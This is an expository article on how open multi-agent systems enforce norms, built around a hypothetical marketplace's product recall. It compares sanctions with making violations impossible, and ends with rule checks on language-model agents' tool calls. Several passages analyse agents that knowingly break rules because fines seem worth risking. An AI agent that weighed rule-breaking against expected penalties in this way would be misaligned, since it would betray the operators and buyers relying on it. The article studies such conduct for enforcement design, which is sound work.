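# Enforcing norms in open multi-agent systems whose members may not know the norms

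## Open systems, norms and violations

Norm enforcement in open multi-agent systems means detecting and responding to rule-breaking by software agents that the system's operator did not build and cannot look inside. An agent is a program that acts without step-by-step instruction. *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco's doctoral thesis from Valencia, follows a standard definition in which an agent responds to its environment, pursues its own plans or objectives, and communicates with other agents in some language. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that interact.

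Early research on norms for multi-agent systems assumed a closed setting, in which agents cooperated towards a common objective and the designer wrote the rules into their code. This approach works badly when agents come from many sources. Built-in rules go out of date when circumstances change, as Criado Pacheco notes, and agents meet others that follow different rules. A more basic problem is that the operator of a shared system cannot write rules into a stranger's agent without access to its code.

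An online marketplace is a familiar example of the problem. Merchants send software agents to a platform, where the agents list products, set prices and accept orders. One selling agent may be a short script that only undercuts the cheapest rival. Another may run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and plan a week of sales in advance. Both send the platform the same kinds of input: listings, messages and orders. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues also use commerce as their main example in *Regulated MAS*. They point out that nobody can prevent a seller from failing to ship goods that the buyer has paid for, so the parties need rules and usually a third party to back them. In electronic commerce, the marketplace itself commonly issues and enforces the rules.

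Rules in such a system attach to roles. A role is an agent's position, such as seller or buyer, and it carries obligations and rights for its holder. *Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008) reviews models of organisations in which a role also comes with goals, policies that limit how the holder may pursue them, and sometimes authority over the holders of other roles. An agent usually receives its role when it enters, so a rule for sellers also covers sellers that have not yet arrived.

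### What makes a system open

The word "open" covers several features that often occur together but need not. Artikis and Pitt call a system open when its members' internal architecture is not public, its members do not necessarily share a notion of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their behaviour. They deliberately leave free entry and exit out of the definition, though they acknowledge that many other authors treat it as the defining feature. Criado Pacheco emphasises differently built participants, untrustworthy members and conflicting individual goals. Noriega and colleagues add that an agent likely to break rules may be malicious or merely incompetent.

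A system can have some of these features without others, as a few invented cases show. A warehouse company might run robots from four manufacturers, each with sealed control software. The robots' internal states are hidden, but they all work for the same company, and none joins unless the company buys it. When a firm starts and stops thousands of copies of its own program, agents constantly enter and leave, but the firm's engineers can read and rewrite the code. In a trading contest whose entrants must publish their source code, the agents have different makers and opposed goals, but the organiser can inspect them all. Two companies that settle a dispute through negotiating agents may trust each other very little, but nobody else can join.

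An operator's remedies for misconduct depend on which features are present. The warehouse company can send a robot back to its maker, the firm can correct its own program, and the contest organiser can read an entrant's code to check whether it takes account of a rule. The marketplace has only a version of the first of these remedies. It can expel a seller, but the merchant behind that seller may come back with another agent.

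For enforcement purposes, an open multi-agent system is one that agents from different makers can enter and leave, and whose operator cannot inspect or change the agents' internal states. Such systems nearly always involve limited trust and conflicting goals. In a marketplace, for example, the operator cannot check whether sellers are honest, even if most of them are.

### The parts of a norm

In everyday English a norm can be an average or a typical pattern. In this field a norm is a conditional rule that obliges or forbids an action or a state of affairs for agents in a given role. Criado Pacheco writes a norm as a list of seven parts:

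⟨D, C, T, A, E, S, R⟩

D is the modality, which fixes whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition. The thesis also allows permissions, as exceptions to more general norms. C is the action or state that the norm regulates, and T is the target role. A, the activation condition, describes when the norm begins to bind, and E, the expiry condition, describes when it stops. S is the sanction for a violation and R is the reward for compliance, and either may be empty. Her example is a traffic rule that obliges car drivers to slow down in an area with heavy rain. The rain activates the obligation, which expires when the rain ends. The sanction is a penalty, and there is no reward.

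The marketplace needs two norms of this kind for product recalls. When the platform announces a recall, every seller must confirm within 48 hours that the product is off sale, and no seller may sell the product until the platform lifts the recall. The amounts in the table are arbitrary.

| Part | Confirmation norm | Sales ban |
|---|---|---|
| Modality (D) | Obligation | Prohibition |
| Regulated action (C) | Confirm to the platform that product P is off sale | Sell product P |
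| Target role (T) | Seller | Seller |
| Activation condition (A) | The platform announces a recall of P | The platform announces a recall of P |
| Expiry condition (E) | 48 hours have passed since the announcement | The platform lifts the recall of P |
| Sanction (S) | A fine of 50 euros | A fine of 500 euros for each sale |
| Reward (R) | One point on the seller's reputation score | None |

Both norms contain a variable, P, and bind nobody until a recall occurs. Suppose the platform recalls a kettle at nine on Monday morning. The announcement meets both activation conditions, and the platform replaces P with the kettle throughout each norm. This produces two norm instances, which are concrete norms with the particulars filled in. One obliges sellers to confirm by nine on Wednesday morning that the kettle is off sale, and the other forbids them to sell it. For this substitution to work, Criado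 Pacheco requires every variable in the other parts of a norm to appear in its activation condition. A second recall, of a toaster, would produce two more instances of the same two norms.

The expiry condition marks the end of a period of validity in the sales ban and a deadline in the confirmation norm. *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2012) builds this difference into its rules for judging behaviour. An obligation counts as violated if it expires before the platform has observed the required action, and a prohibition does if the platform observes the forbidden action while the instance is still active.

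A designer could easily overlook some consequences of these rules. If the platform lifts the kettle recall after ten hours because the manufacturer had named the wrong model, the sales ban ends at once, but sellers still owe a confirmation about a product they may now sell. Letting the confirmation norm also expire when the recall is lifted would make matters worse, because an obligation that expires unfulfilled is a violation, and every seller that had not yet confirmed would be fined at the tenth hour. Criado and colleagues also allow a norm to be deleted, which cancels its instances without penalty, but deletion would cancel the confirmations still due for the toaster as well.

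Free entry causes a similar problem. In the same scheme, an active instance covers any agent that takes on the target role later, so a seller that joins 40 hours after the announcement has eight hours to confirm.

Both norms also rest on definitions. Criado Pacheco calls such definitions constitutive norms, and they take the form "this counts as that": in her example, driving above 50 kilometres an hour in a Spanish town counts as a driving offence. On the marketplace, an order counts as a sale at the moment the seller accepts it. A kettle that a seller sold on Sunday and shipped on Tuesday therefore falls outside the ban. (A platform more worried about faulty kettles than about paperwork might well choose the date of shipping instead.)

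The confirmation norm regulates the act of confirming, not the state of the shop. A seller who withdraws the kettle within a minute but sends no message violates the norm, and a seller who sends the message complies even if the kettle is still on sale.

### Constraints, goals and conventions

An agent can break a norm but not a hard constraint. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) therefore call norms soft constraints in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*. Noriega and colleagues remark that a rule an agent could not violate would look less like a norm and more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. Singh's lecture slides, *Norms and Organizations* (2025), require that a norm be possible to violate. Replacing a norm with a hard constraint is known as regimentation. A platform would regiment the sales ban if it deleted the kettle from every catalogue and rejected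 all orders for it.

Artikis and Pitt describe an influential line of work by Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz on "social laws", which prohibit certain actions in certain states of the system. Agents could break these laws, but the approach assumes that every member complies, so it needs no sanctions. Artikis and Pitt conclude that open systems need further mechanisms to deal with agents that do not conform.

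An agent's goals are its own, whereas norms are imposed from outside. Boella and colleagues borrow the sociologist Göran Therborn's distinction between acting because one wants to do the right thing and acting to achieve one's ends. A selling agent whose goal is to clear its stock has a reason to keep selling the kettle, and the ban gives it a reason to stop. In a closed system, the designer could resolve this conflict by making obedience one of the agent's goals. The marketplace cannot do this. It can make the sale expensive with a fine, but a fine only influences agents that take it into account.

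The boundary with conventions is less clear, because many authors count conventions as a kind of norm. Criado Pacheco separates the two by origin and enforcement. An institution issues its norms explicitly, keeps them in force until it abolishes them, and empowers somebody to punish violations. A convention grows out of the members' behaviour, as smart dress at a gala does, and they uphold it through reproach or exclusion. If most sellers on the marketplace end their prices in 99 cents, that is at most a convention, and the platform has no grounds to fine a seller that charges a round sum. A pattern in one agent's behaviour is weaker still. Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, reserve the word "habit" for patterns that a single individual forms in response to its environment.

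### Violation, monitoring and sanction

An agent violates a norm when it fails to do what an active obligation requires or does what an active prohibition forbids. Criado and colleagues tie violation to what the platform observes, which suits software but treats a violation and its detection as the same thing. A merchant whose agent arranges a kettle sale by private e-mail has broken the ban whether or not any record of the sale reaches the platform.

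Monitoring means observing behaviour to decide whether an agent has fulfilled or violated a norm, and a monitor is the component or agent that does this. A monitor can detect a violation of the sales ban by observing that an agent has accepted an order, but to detect a violation of the confirmation norm it must establish that no confirmation was given, which it cannot do before the deadline.

A sanction is a consequence that the system imposes on an agent for violating a norm, such as a fine, a loss of reputation, or expulsion. Software owns no money, so someone else has to pay a selling agent's fine. Noriega and colleagues call this party the principal, the person or organisation that the agent represents, and hold that in settings such as commerce the principal must bear the consequences.

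At nine on Wednesday, the platform has a list of sellers that have not confirmed. Some of these agents may have processed the recall notice correctly and calculated that ignoring it was worth paying 50 euros. Others may be pricing scripts with no representation of recalls or any other rule. One may have crashed on Monday afternoon. The confirmations that did arrive are not much more informative, because a program that answers "confirmed" to every message from the platform also earns the reputation point.

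Compliance with the sales ban is even harder to interpret, because a script that never stocked the kettle obeys the ban without knowing about it. The same script will almost certainly break the confirmation norm, since hardly any program sends the required message by accident. The platform can see what each seller did, within the limits of its records, but it cannot inspect the agent to find out why. It therefore needs a way to enforce the rule without knowing which sellers have understood it.

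## Norm-aware and norm-unaware agents

A norm-aware agent can represent norms and use them to decide what to do, whether or not it complies. A norm-unaware agent has no representation of the norms, so it complies with or violates them without knowing it. The word "aware" covers several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others.

### The abilities involved

A norm-aware agent must represent the norm in a form that its decision procedure can consult. A selling program with a fixed instruction to delete any product on the recall list reliably withdraws a recalled kettle, but it is norm-unaware because it has no rule to weigh against a fine or to replace when the platform changes its policy. An agent that does hold the rule must also recognise when the rule applies, by noticing that the activation condition has come true and that the agent has the target role. It must be able to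 predict the sanction, and all this information must be able to change what it does.

Criado Pacheco draws finer distinctions, comparing nine published agent designs on six abilities: representing norms, acquiring new ones, deciding whether to accept them, judging whether they are relevant, resolving conflicts between norms and goals, and deciding whether to comply. No design has more than four of these abilities. She separates conflict resolution from the decision to comply because some agents break a norm only when it conflicts with something else, while others can break it deliberately without any conflict.

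The designs in her review differ most in that last decision. Agents built on the NoA architecture have no goals of their own and try to fulfil every norm. Agents designed by López y López follow one of several strategies. A "greedy" agent obeys norms that carry a reward, so in the kettle recall it would send the confirmation, which earns a reputation point, and ignore the sales ban, which earns nothing. A "rebellious" agent obeys no norms but is still norm-aware.

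### Five sellers and one recall

Suppose that five sellers have the recalled kettle in stock on Monday morning.

Alder's agent reads the notice, withdraws the kettle and confirms by noon. Birch's agent understands both norms but keeps selling without confirming. It earns 10 euros on each kettle and the fine is 500 euros, so selling is profitable if fewer than one sale in fifty leads to a fine. Cedar's agent works from last year's rules, which allowed 72 hours for the confirmation. It withdraws the kettle at once but confirms on Thursday at eight, almost a day late. Dogwood's agent also withdraws the kettle, but its merchant has to approve every official statement and is on holiday until Friday. Elm's agent is a pricing script with no code for recall notices, so it keeps selling.

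| Seller | Represents the norms | Recognises that they apply | Predicts the fines | Confirms in time | Sells the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cedar | An old version | Yes | For the wrong deadline | No | No |
| Dogwood | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elm | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Birch and Elm leave the same record, although Birch's agent has every ability in the table and Elm's has none. Cedar and Dogwood also look alike at nine on Wednesday. A higher risk of detection might change Birch's calculation, while Cedar's agent would need only the current rules. Dogwood's agent needs authority that only its merchant can give, and Elm's merchant would have to write new code. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates monitoring observable behaviour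 from assessing the type of disobedience behind it.

### How an agent can weigh a norm

Criado Pacheco describes in detail how to build an agent that makes such decisions. Her design, n-BDI, extends a standard architecture in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires for certain outcomes, and intentions to carry out plans. Each belief and desire has a degree between 0 and 1. n-BDI adds two stores, one for the norms in force and one for the norm instances currently active. "Bridge rules" connect the stores by adding a new statement to one when particular statements appear in others.

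Her running example is a software assistant that plans car routes for a human user and has to take account of the heavy-rain norm. The assistant learns of the norm through messages from other agents, called experts, which also report its salience, or importance in the society. Three experts rate the salience at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The assistant averages the ratings, giving less weight to experts with a poor reputation and to those who disagree with others of similar standing. The thesis arrives at 0.35. (It swaps two intermediate values on the way. Its formula actually gives 0.33, but the difference does not affect the outcome.)

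In simulations, agents that combined opinions in this way misjudged salience by about 17 per cent on average with five experts and by 6 per cent with fifty. Agents that trusted only the most reputable expert misjudged it by 23 and 15 per cent respectively. The simulated experts made random errors but never lied, which is an optimistic assumption for an open system.

At this point the assistant holds the norm but does not yet treat it as binding. A weather service then reports a 75 per cent probability of heavy rain in one area, and the assistant thinks it 50 per cent likely that its user is a car driver. It combines these two degrees, *a* and *b*, into a degree of relevance:

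relevance = *ab* / (1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*)

The result is 0.75. A degree of 0.5 is neutral in this formula. Two degrees above 0.5 reinforce each other, and two below it give a result lower than either.

The assistant now works out its willingness to comply, on a scale from −1 to 1. Following the social theorist Jon Elster, Criado Pacheco takes a weighted average of three factors:

willingness = (*w*₁ × interest + *w*₂ × expectation + *w*₃ × emotion) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

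Interest measures how well compliance itself suits the agent's desires. The user has a fast new car and wants to show it off, so interest is −0.9. Expectation covers sanctions and rewards. The user is rich and only mildly dislikes penalties, and the norm offers no reward, so expectation is 0.25. Emotion combines the shame of violating the norm, which equals the norm's salience, with hope or fear about the violation's consequences. The assistant believes that failing to slow down has a 25 per cent chance of causing an accident, which the user very much wants to avoid, and emotion is 1. With equal weights, willingness is (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or about 0.12.

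The threshold for compliance in the example is 0.1, so the assistant adopts a new desire to slow down. Applying the relevance formula to 0.75 and 0.12 gives this desire a strength of 0.29. The user's wish to drive fast remains, with a strength of 0.9. The agent resolves such conflicts by keeping the set of statements that fit together best, and then chooses a plan, so it can decide in favour of a norm and still break it.

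The decision in the example is close and depends on a questionable measure of fear. The thesis multiplies the undesirability of each consequence by its probability, then divides by the sum of the probabilities. When there is only one consequence, the probability cancels out, so a one-in-a-thousand accident counts as much as a one-in-four accident. If fear were proportional to the 25 per cent chance, emotion would be about 0.51 and willingness about −0.05, so the assistant would not adopt the desire to slow down.

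The weights represent the agent's personality. An egoist agent gives weight only to interest, so its willingness in the same situation is −0.9, which is low enough that the design lets it form a desire to break the norm. It has the same information about the rule, the rain and the penalty as the compliant assistant.

For simplicity, Criado Pacheco assumes that enforcement is perfect and every offender is sanctioned. She suggests that agents could instead weight a sanction by how often they have seen it imposed. An agent like Birch's, which expects to escape most fines, would need that extension. Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, describes a simpler kind of norm-aware agent. Its obligations and prohibitions come with fixed numerical priorities and sanctions, which it uses to decide whether to conform.

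### Telling agents which norms apply

Cedar's agent would have complied if it had known the current deadline. In *How to Concretize Norms in NMAS?*, Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues describe DynaCROM, a system that supplies this kind of information. They consider it unreasonable to expect a visiting agent to know all of a system's norms in advance. DynaCROM tells each agent which norms bind it in its present context, which includes its role, organisation and location.

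An example of DynaCROM's use comes from Australian television, where every broadcaster must show an age rating for its programmes. The ABC and SBS corporations use ratings for ages 12, 14 and 18, while the Nine corporation uses only 15 and 18. A developer first describes the domain as a set of linked concepts, such as corporations and government agencies, and attaches each norm to the concept it belongs to. The developer then writes rules for passing norms along the links, for instance from a government to its territory and then to the organisations there. An inference engine applies these rules to determine which norms apply to each broadcaster. An agent working for GTV, Nine's station in Melbourne, learns that it must use the ratings 15 and 18 and subtitle foreign programmes in English. If Nine adds a rating for age 13, its stations receive the new list the next time DynaCROM runs, without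 a restart.

On the marketplace, a service like this would send Cedar's agent the 48-hour deadline. It would send only the norms that concern the agent, so the agent would have less work recognising which norms apply. The other sellers would gain little, because Birch's and Dogwood's agents already have the information and Elm's script has no code to process the message.

Developers using DynaCROM also have to write the methods for their agent's role under the exact names it prescribes, and an agent that needs a detail such as the subtitle language has to request it. Felicíssimo and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on developers collectively accepting it. They leave enforcement to a separate tool, SCAAR, which gives agents the ability to monitor themselves and avoid violations, but a marketplace could not add that ability to a stranger's agent.

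### Agents that run on language models

Suppose a merchant uses a language model to run its shop and puts the marketplace's rules in the model's prompt. The agent has a representation of the norm, and it may recognise a "withdrawal notice" as a recall even if the rule uses a different word. It may also state the fine correctly when asked.

None of this shows that the rule affects the agent's choices. The designer of an n-BDI agent can look up its willingness value and threshold, but a language model has no such values to inspect, so the evidence has to come from its behaviour. The merchant could run the agent on the same orders several times, with the rule in the prompt, without it, and with a different deadline. If the agent's behaviour changes accordingly, it is norm-aware with respect to that rule. If it withdraws the kettle every time, it may be acting on a general caution about recalled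 goods learned in training.

Two agents that run on the same model can also differ in whether they know the norms. If one merchant includes the rules in its agent's prompt and another leaves them out, both agents can represent norms, but the second does not have these particular ones. The platform cannot read either prompt. Experiments are needed to measure how often a rule changes an agent's conduct, even when the prompt includes it.

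### How much non-compliance a system can bear

Some sellers in a marketplace will always be unaware of its norms, and others will know them and refuse to comply. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, ask how far a set of norms remains effective when some agents do not comply. They allow for accidents, such as a lost message, as well as for rational refusal and deliberately irrational behaviour like that of a computer virus. They also doubt that incentives and penalties are enough, because a designer cannot always make compliance the best choice for everyone, and penalties are of little use where violations are hard to detect or offenders are in another country.

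Their model represents a system as a graph of possible states. Each arrow in the graph is a step that one agent can take, and the norms mark some arrows as forbidden. When an agent complies, its forbidden arrows drop out of the graph, and when it does not comply, they stay. The designer has an objective, and the norms are effective if the objective holds in the graph that is left. This leads to several measures:

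- A group of agents is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the other agents do.
- A group is *necessary* if the objective never holds unless all its members comply.
- The norms are *k-sufficient* if compliance by any *k* or more agents achieves the objective, and *k-necessary* if the objective never holds with fewer than *k* compliant agents. They are *k-robust* if both are true for the same *k*.
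- The *resilience* of the norms is the largest number of non-compliant agents that the system can tolerate, whichever agents they are.

Suppose four sellers hold 1,000 recalled kettles between them. W and X have 400 each, and Y and Z have 100 each. The platform aims to reduce the number on sale to 100 or fewer. Sellers that comply withdraw their whole stock, but the others may leave all of theirs on sale.

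| Sellers that comply | Kettles that may remain on sale | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y and Z | 0 | Met |
| W, X and Y | 100 | Met |
| W, X and Z | 100 | Met |
| W and X | 200 | Missed |
| W, Y and Z | 400 | Missed |
| X, Y and Z | 400 | Missed |

W and X are both necessary, since the objective fails if either one refuses to comply, but they are not sufficient because Y or Z must also comply. At least three sellers must comply, so the norms are 3-necessary, but some groups of three fail, so the norms are only 4-sufficient. No single *k* satisfies both conditions, so the norms are not *k*-robust for any *k*. Their resilience is 0, because a refusal by W alone defeats the objective.

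The distribution of stock matters as well as the strictness of the limit. If the platform tolerated 250 kettles, W and X together would be sufficient, but resilience would still be 0. If the limit were 250 and each seller had 250 kettles, any three sellers would be sufficient, but no two would be. The norms would then be 3-robust, with a resilience of 1.

These measures count compliance regardless of its cause, so a platform with limited staff would do best to start with W and X, even if their agents don't understand the recall.

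Checking the measures can be harder than in the example. If an objective must hold however events unfold, like the limit on kettles, it is enough to test a group assuming that nobody else complies. Ågotnes and colleagues show that this shortcut fails for objectives that require something to remain possible. Suppose safety inspectors need to be able to buy one of the kettles for testing. They can if only W complies, but not if all four sellers do. In general, deciding whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. With 20 sellers, there are more than a million possible groups.

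The model also takes the set of agents as fixed. In one of the paper's examples, four people at a conference share a printer, two scanners and three computers, and the resilience of their sharing rule rises from 0 to 1 when one of them leaves. A new arrival can lower resilience. If a fifth seller joins the marketplace on Tuesday with 200 recalled kettles and the limit is still 100, that seller's compliance becomes necessary too, and the platform's calculation from Monday no longer holds.

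## Why making violations impossible fails in open systems

The marketplace could regiment the sales ban by rejecting every order for the recalled kettle. Sellers then could not break the ban, whether or not they understood the recall or meant to obey it. Sanction-based enforcement instead leaves violations possible, detects them and responds afterwards. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum compare the two approaches in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* for electronic institutions, which are software environments that govern agents' dealings through explicit norms. They point out that online shops already regiment one norm by not delivering goods until the customer agrees to a card payment.

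Sanction-based enforcement is more complex because someone has to check for violations and someone has to respond to them. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with organ transplants in Spain. One norm forbids the national transplant organisation to use racial data when it allocates organs. Another requires inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a third requires that a hospital be fined if they find such data in use. Inspectors can neglect their checks, so the added norms may need enforcement as well.

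A chess program accepts only legal moves, but at a tournament a player can move a rook diagonally. The referee should notice, and as a second layer of checking, a committee may annul the game if the referee does not. In software the designer normally programs the referee, so Grossi and colleagues consider one layer enough. They add that this could change if institutions began to hire outside agents as enforcers.

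### Two systems that filter messages

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that runs electronic institutions. The designer divides an institution into scenes, such as an auction room, and draws a graph of the conversation in each. The nodes are stages of the conversation, and the arrows are the messages that lead from one stage to the next, with the roles that may send them and any limits on their content. Another graph shows which scenes an agent in a given role may move between.

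AMELI assigns a "governor" to every visiting agent, and the agent can communicate only with that governor. A separate program, the scene manager, runs each scene. A bid in an auction takes this route:

1. The agent sends the bid to its governor.
2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager compares the bid with the graph, the current stage and the limits on content.
4. If the bid is valid, the scene manager moves the scene to its next stage and sends the bid to the governors of the other agents concerned, which pass it on.
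5. If the bid is invalid, the other agents never receive it, and the governor informs the bidder that the action failed.

In a demonstration, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the bid because it broke one of the limits on content.

AMELI can block a forbidden message, but it cannot make an agent send a required one. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records an obligation to pay and deletes the record once the buyer has paid. Esteva and colleagues describe no response to a buyer that never pays.

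Four years earlier, Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, had divided the work differently by placing a controller beside each agent. Every controller holds a copy of the group's law and a record of its agent's standing, which the agent cannot alter. When the agent sends a message or one arrives for it, the controller applies the law to the message and the record to get a list of operations to carry out. If the list is empty, the message goes no further.

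The main example is a database whose clients have a limited budget of queries. When a client with a budget of 3 sends a query, its controller checks that the budget is positive, reduces it to 2 and forwards the query to the database's controller, together with a short code computed from the text of the law. The receiving controller delivers the query only if the code matches its own copy of the law. If the client's budget had been 0, its controller would have dropped the query. Clients may give each other part of their budgets, but only a "regulator" can create new budget.

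Law-governed interaction can also regiment some obligations. In an extended version of the example, a client that makes no query for ten seconds must give up its budget. The controller then returns the budget to the regulator without any action by the client. This works only where the controller can do what the agent owes. A controller could send the recall confirmation for every seller at the 48th hour, but the platform would learn nothing from a message its own software wrote.

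Both systems have the great advantage of binding norm-unaware agents as firmly as norm-aware ones. If a controller drops its messages, Elm's pricing script cannot sell the kettle, and neither can Birch's agent, which had worked out that the fines were worth risking. Minsky and Ungureanu explicitly include violations caused by ignorance of the law. They write that an agent does not need to know the law in detail, although a database client has to understand budgets to plan its queries.

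The protection costs some time. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that controllers add about 2 per cent to the time a message takes over a long-distance network if each one runs on its agent's own machine. However, an agent's owner could tamper with a controller there. With trusted controllers elsewhere on the network, which would suit a marketplace of strangers better, the estimate rises to about 200 per cent. (Both figures assume a faster controller than their prototype, but network delays account for nearly all of the larger one.)

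An operator that relied on regimentation alone would need four premises to be true:

- Every relevant action passes through a channel that the operator controls.
- The operator knows the norms in advance.
- The operator's software can recognise a violation before the action takes effect.
- No violation is ever desirable.

### Actions outside the channel

AMELI and law-governed interaction control messages, but much of commerce happens outside those messages. A governor can reject an order for the kettle, but it cannot make a seller ship a toaster that a buyer has paid for or stop a merchant from selling kettles by private e-mail.

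One argument for regimentation is that an operator can make its channel hard to do without. Joining a group under law-governed interaction is voluntary, but if the database answers only queries sent under the budget law, anyone who wants its data has to accept a budget. The marketplace has similar power over merchants who need its buyers. It could also hold each payment until a carrier has scanned the parcel. Sellers would then no longer profit from failing to ship, but a buyer whose toaster was never sent would still not receive it.

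In *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, Minsky (2014) later proposed building such control into a whole distributed system. His framework governs messages between the system's components, and between them and their environment, regardless of the components' code. Even so, a seller's private mailbox lies outside the marketplace's system, so the premise holds only for what sellers do on the platform.

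### Norms that nobody has written yet

Grossi and colleagues cite AMELI as an example of full regimentation, which they consider inflexible because the designer must know every possible move in advance. If Alder's agent offered to exchange its customers' recalled kettles for new ones, and the designer had drawn no arrow for an exchange, the scene manager would reject the offer. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) complained that existing implementations mostly constrained agents' behaviour and so severely limited their autonomy. One of those colleagues, Rodríguez-Aguilar, had also co-written the AMELI paper.

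A designer could instead allow everything that no rule forbids. The system would then accept Alder's exchange. If the ban mentions only sales, the system would also accept a listing that gives the kettle away to anyone who buys a 40-euro tea towel.

Knowing the norms "in advance" only means that the operator has to know them before the action. AMELI loads the description of an institution from a file, so a designer can change the rules without reprogramming the system. Controllers in law-governed interaction can interpret any well-formed law, but a new version has to reach all of them because they reject messages sent under a different version. Norms can also contain variables, so the marketplace needed a recall procedure before Monday but did not need to know that the product would be a kettle.

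Someone has to think of a rule before it can be installed, even though installing it may take only minutes. With sanction-based enforcement, the marketplace can adopt a broad norm against supplying dangerous goods and let its staff decide afterwards whether the tea towel offer broke it. To turn the same norm into a filter, the designer would have to define "dangerous" and "supplying" beforehand.

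### Violations that come to light too late

BIGWire's bid was easy to reject because the fault was visible in the message. But a seller that advertises a used toaster as new sends a well-formed listing, and the buyer discovers the violation only after opening the parcel.

An operator can sometimes delay an action until it can be checked. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose deliverers wait while customers open their parcels and confirm that the contents are in order. No damaged goods would count as delivered, but customers would always have to be at home and deliveries would take much longer. The marketplace could inspect parcels in a warehouse instead, but at three minutes per parcel, inspecting 1,000 parcels a day would take 50 hours of work. Electronic institutions are supposed to make transactions both easier and more trustworthy, and Grossi and colleagues warn that regimentation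 can defeat the first purpose.

Other violations are hard to recognise because they depend on what several agents do. To discourage price-fixing, the marketplace might forbid sellers from changing a price within one minute of a rival's change. Alder's agent lowers the price of its toaster, and Birch's agent does the same twenty seconds later. Under law-governed interaction, a controller's ruling depends only on the current event and its own agent's record. Alder's agent sent nothing to Birch's, so Birch's controller has no record of the first change and cannot block the second. Criado and colleagues object that the framework cannot express a norm that affects one agent because of a message another agent sent independently.

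Minsky and Ungureanu had already described a way around this limit, in which a law redirects all messages to a coordinating agent that keeps a history of the whole group and rules on each message. Law-governed interaction can then enforce any policy that a central coordinator could. The objection therefore holds for controllers that work locally, but not for the framework as a whole.

The solution creates a bottleneck. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that a central coordinator becomes congested at more than 500 messages a second, whereas the separate controllers of *n* agents can together handle about 500*n*. Some shared limits do not need a coordinator during trading. To cap toaster sales at 100 a day, for example, the marketplace could treat them like database queries, dividing 100 units among the sellers and having each controller deduct sales from its own seller's share.

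### Violations worth allowing

If a marketplace rejects every order for a recalled kettle, safety inspectors who want one for testing cannot buy it. Regimentation can allow for exceptions the designer foresees, such as one for accredited inspectors, but it would still block a consumer magazine's laboratory that nobody thought to accredit. If the marketplace fined sellers instead of blocking orders, a seller could supply the laboratory and justify the sale later.

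Grossi and colleagues give two further reasons to leave violations possible. The first is that agents have more strategies to choose from. A chess player could make an illegal move to distract an opponent, for example, though it is hard to see why the organiser of a match would want this. The second reason, reputation, is more persuasive. An institution can lower the reputation of players who break the rules and admit only those with a good record to its tournaments, but it cannot distinguish players this way if illegal moves are impossible.

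Under regimentation, the marketplace could still count how often each agent tries to sell the kettle, because AMELI's monitoring screen shows rejected messages. But the count would mostly identify the wrong agents. Elm's script may keep trying all week, while Birch's agent has no reason to try because it knows the platform will reject the sale.

The premise does seem true for some norms. A seller has no honest reason to send orders in another seller's name, for instance, and the marketplace loses nothing by making that impossible.

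### Mixed designs

Regimentation and sanctions can work side by side. Grossi and colleagues express the division in a short formula, where *S* is the full set of norms:

Implement(*S*) = Enforce(*S* \ Regiment(*S*))

The backslash means "without". The designer removes the regimented norms from the set, then adds norms for checking and reacting to violations of those that remain. If the designer regiments every norm, there are none left to enforce. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few norms and enforce the others.

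The four premises help to decide which norms belong in which group. The marketplace might sort some of its norms as follows.

| Norm | Within the channel | Can be specified in advance | Recognisable in time | Violation never desirable | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only your own account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regiment |
| Sell no recalled products | Only on the platform | Yes | Yes, for listed products | No, because of testing | Regiment with exceptions, and sanction outside sales |
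| Describe goods accurately | Yes | In part | Rarely | Yes | Sanction |
| Ship what buyers have paid for | No | Yes | No | No, if the seller finds a dangerous fault | Sanction |

Identity checks are never perfect, so the "yes" for accounts assumes that merchants keep their passwords safe. The sales ban needs both treatments because it covers sales on and off the platform.

Criado and colleagues review two mixed designs, one of them their own earlier work. Both use regimentation for norms that preserve the integrity of the application, and sanctions for norms that the system cannot verify or whose violation may be desirable. But Criado and colleagues found that in practice both designs automatically controlled only the norms on access to the platform. Neither automatically controlled norms about the business itself, such as those on shipping, which are the norms for which a marketplace most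 needs sanctions.

Sanctions in turn depend on some regimentation. An operator that expels a seller has to reject the seller's messages from then on, and an operator that takes fines from a deposit has to prevent the seller from withdrawing the money first.

### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model acts through tool calls, structured requests to other programs to do things like refund an order or change a price. Ordinary software carries out each request, so a developer can add a check that runs first. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) names AgentSpec as one system that intercepts agents' actions and checks them against predefined rules.

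*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a more elaborate check named AgentBound. AgentBound first puts each proposed action into a standard form that lists the operation, its target, its parameters, the risk and the context. It then uses three sources to assess the action: the permissions the agent's owner has granted, the owner's policies on how to use them, and the website's description of what the action does, including whether it is reversible. The possible verdicts are to permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and the strictest verdict prevails.

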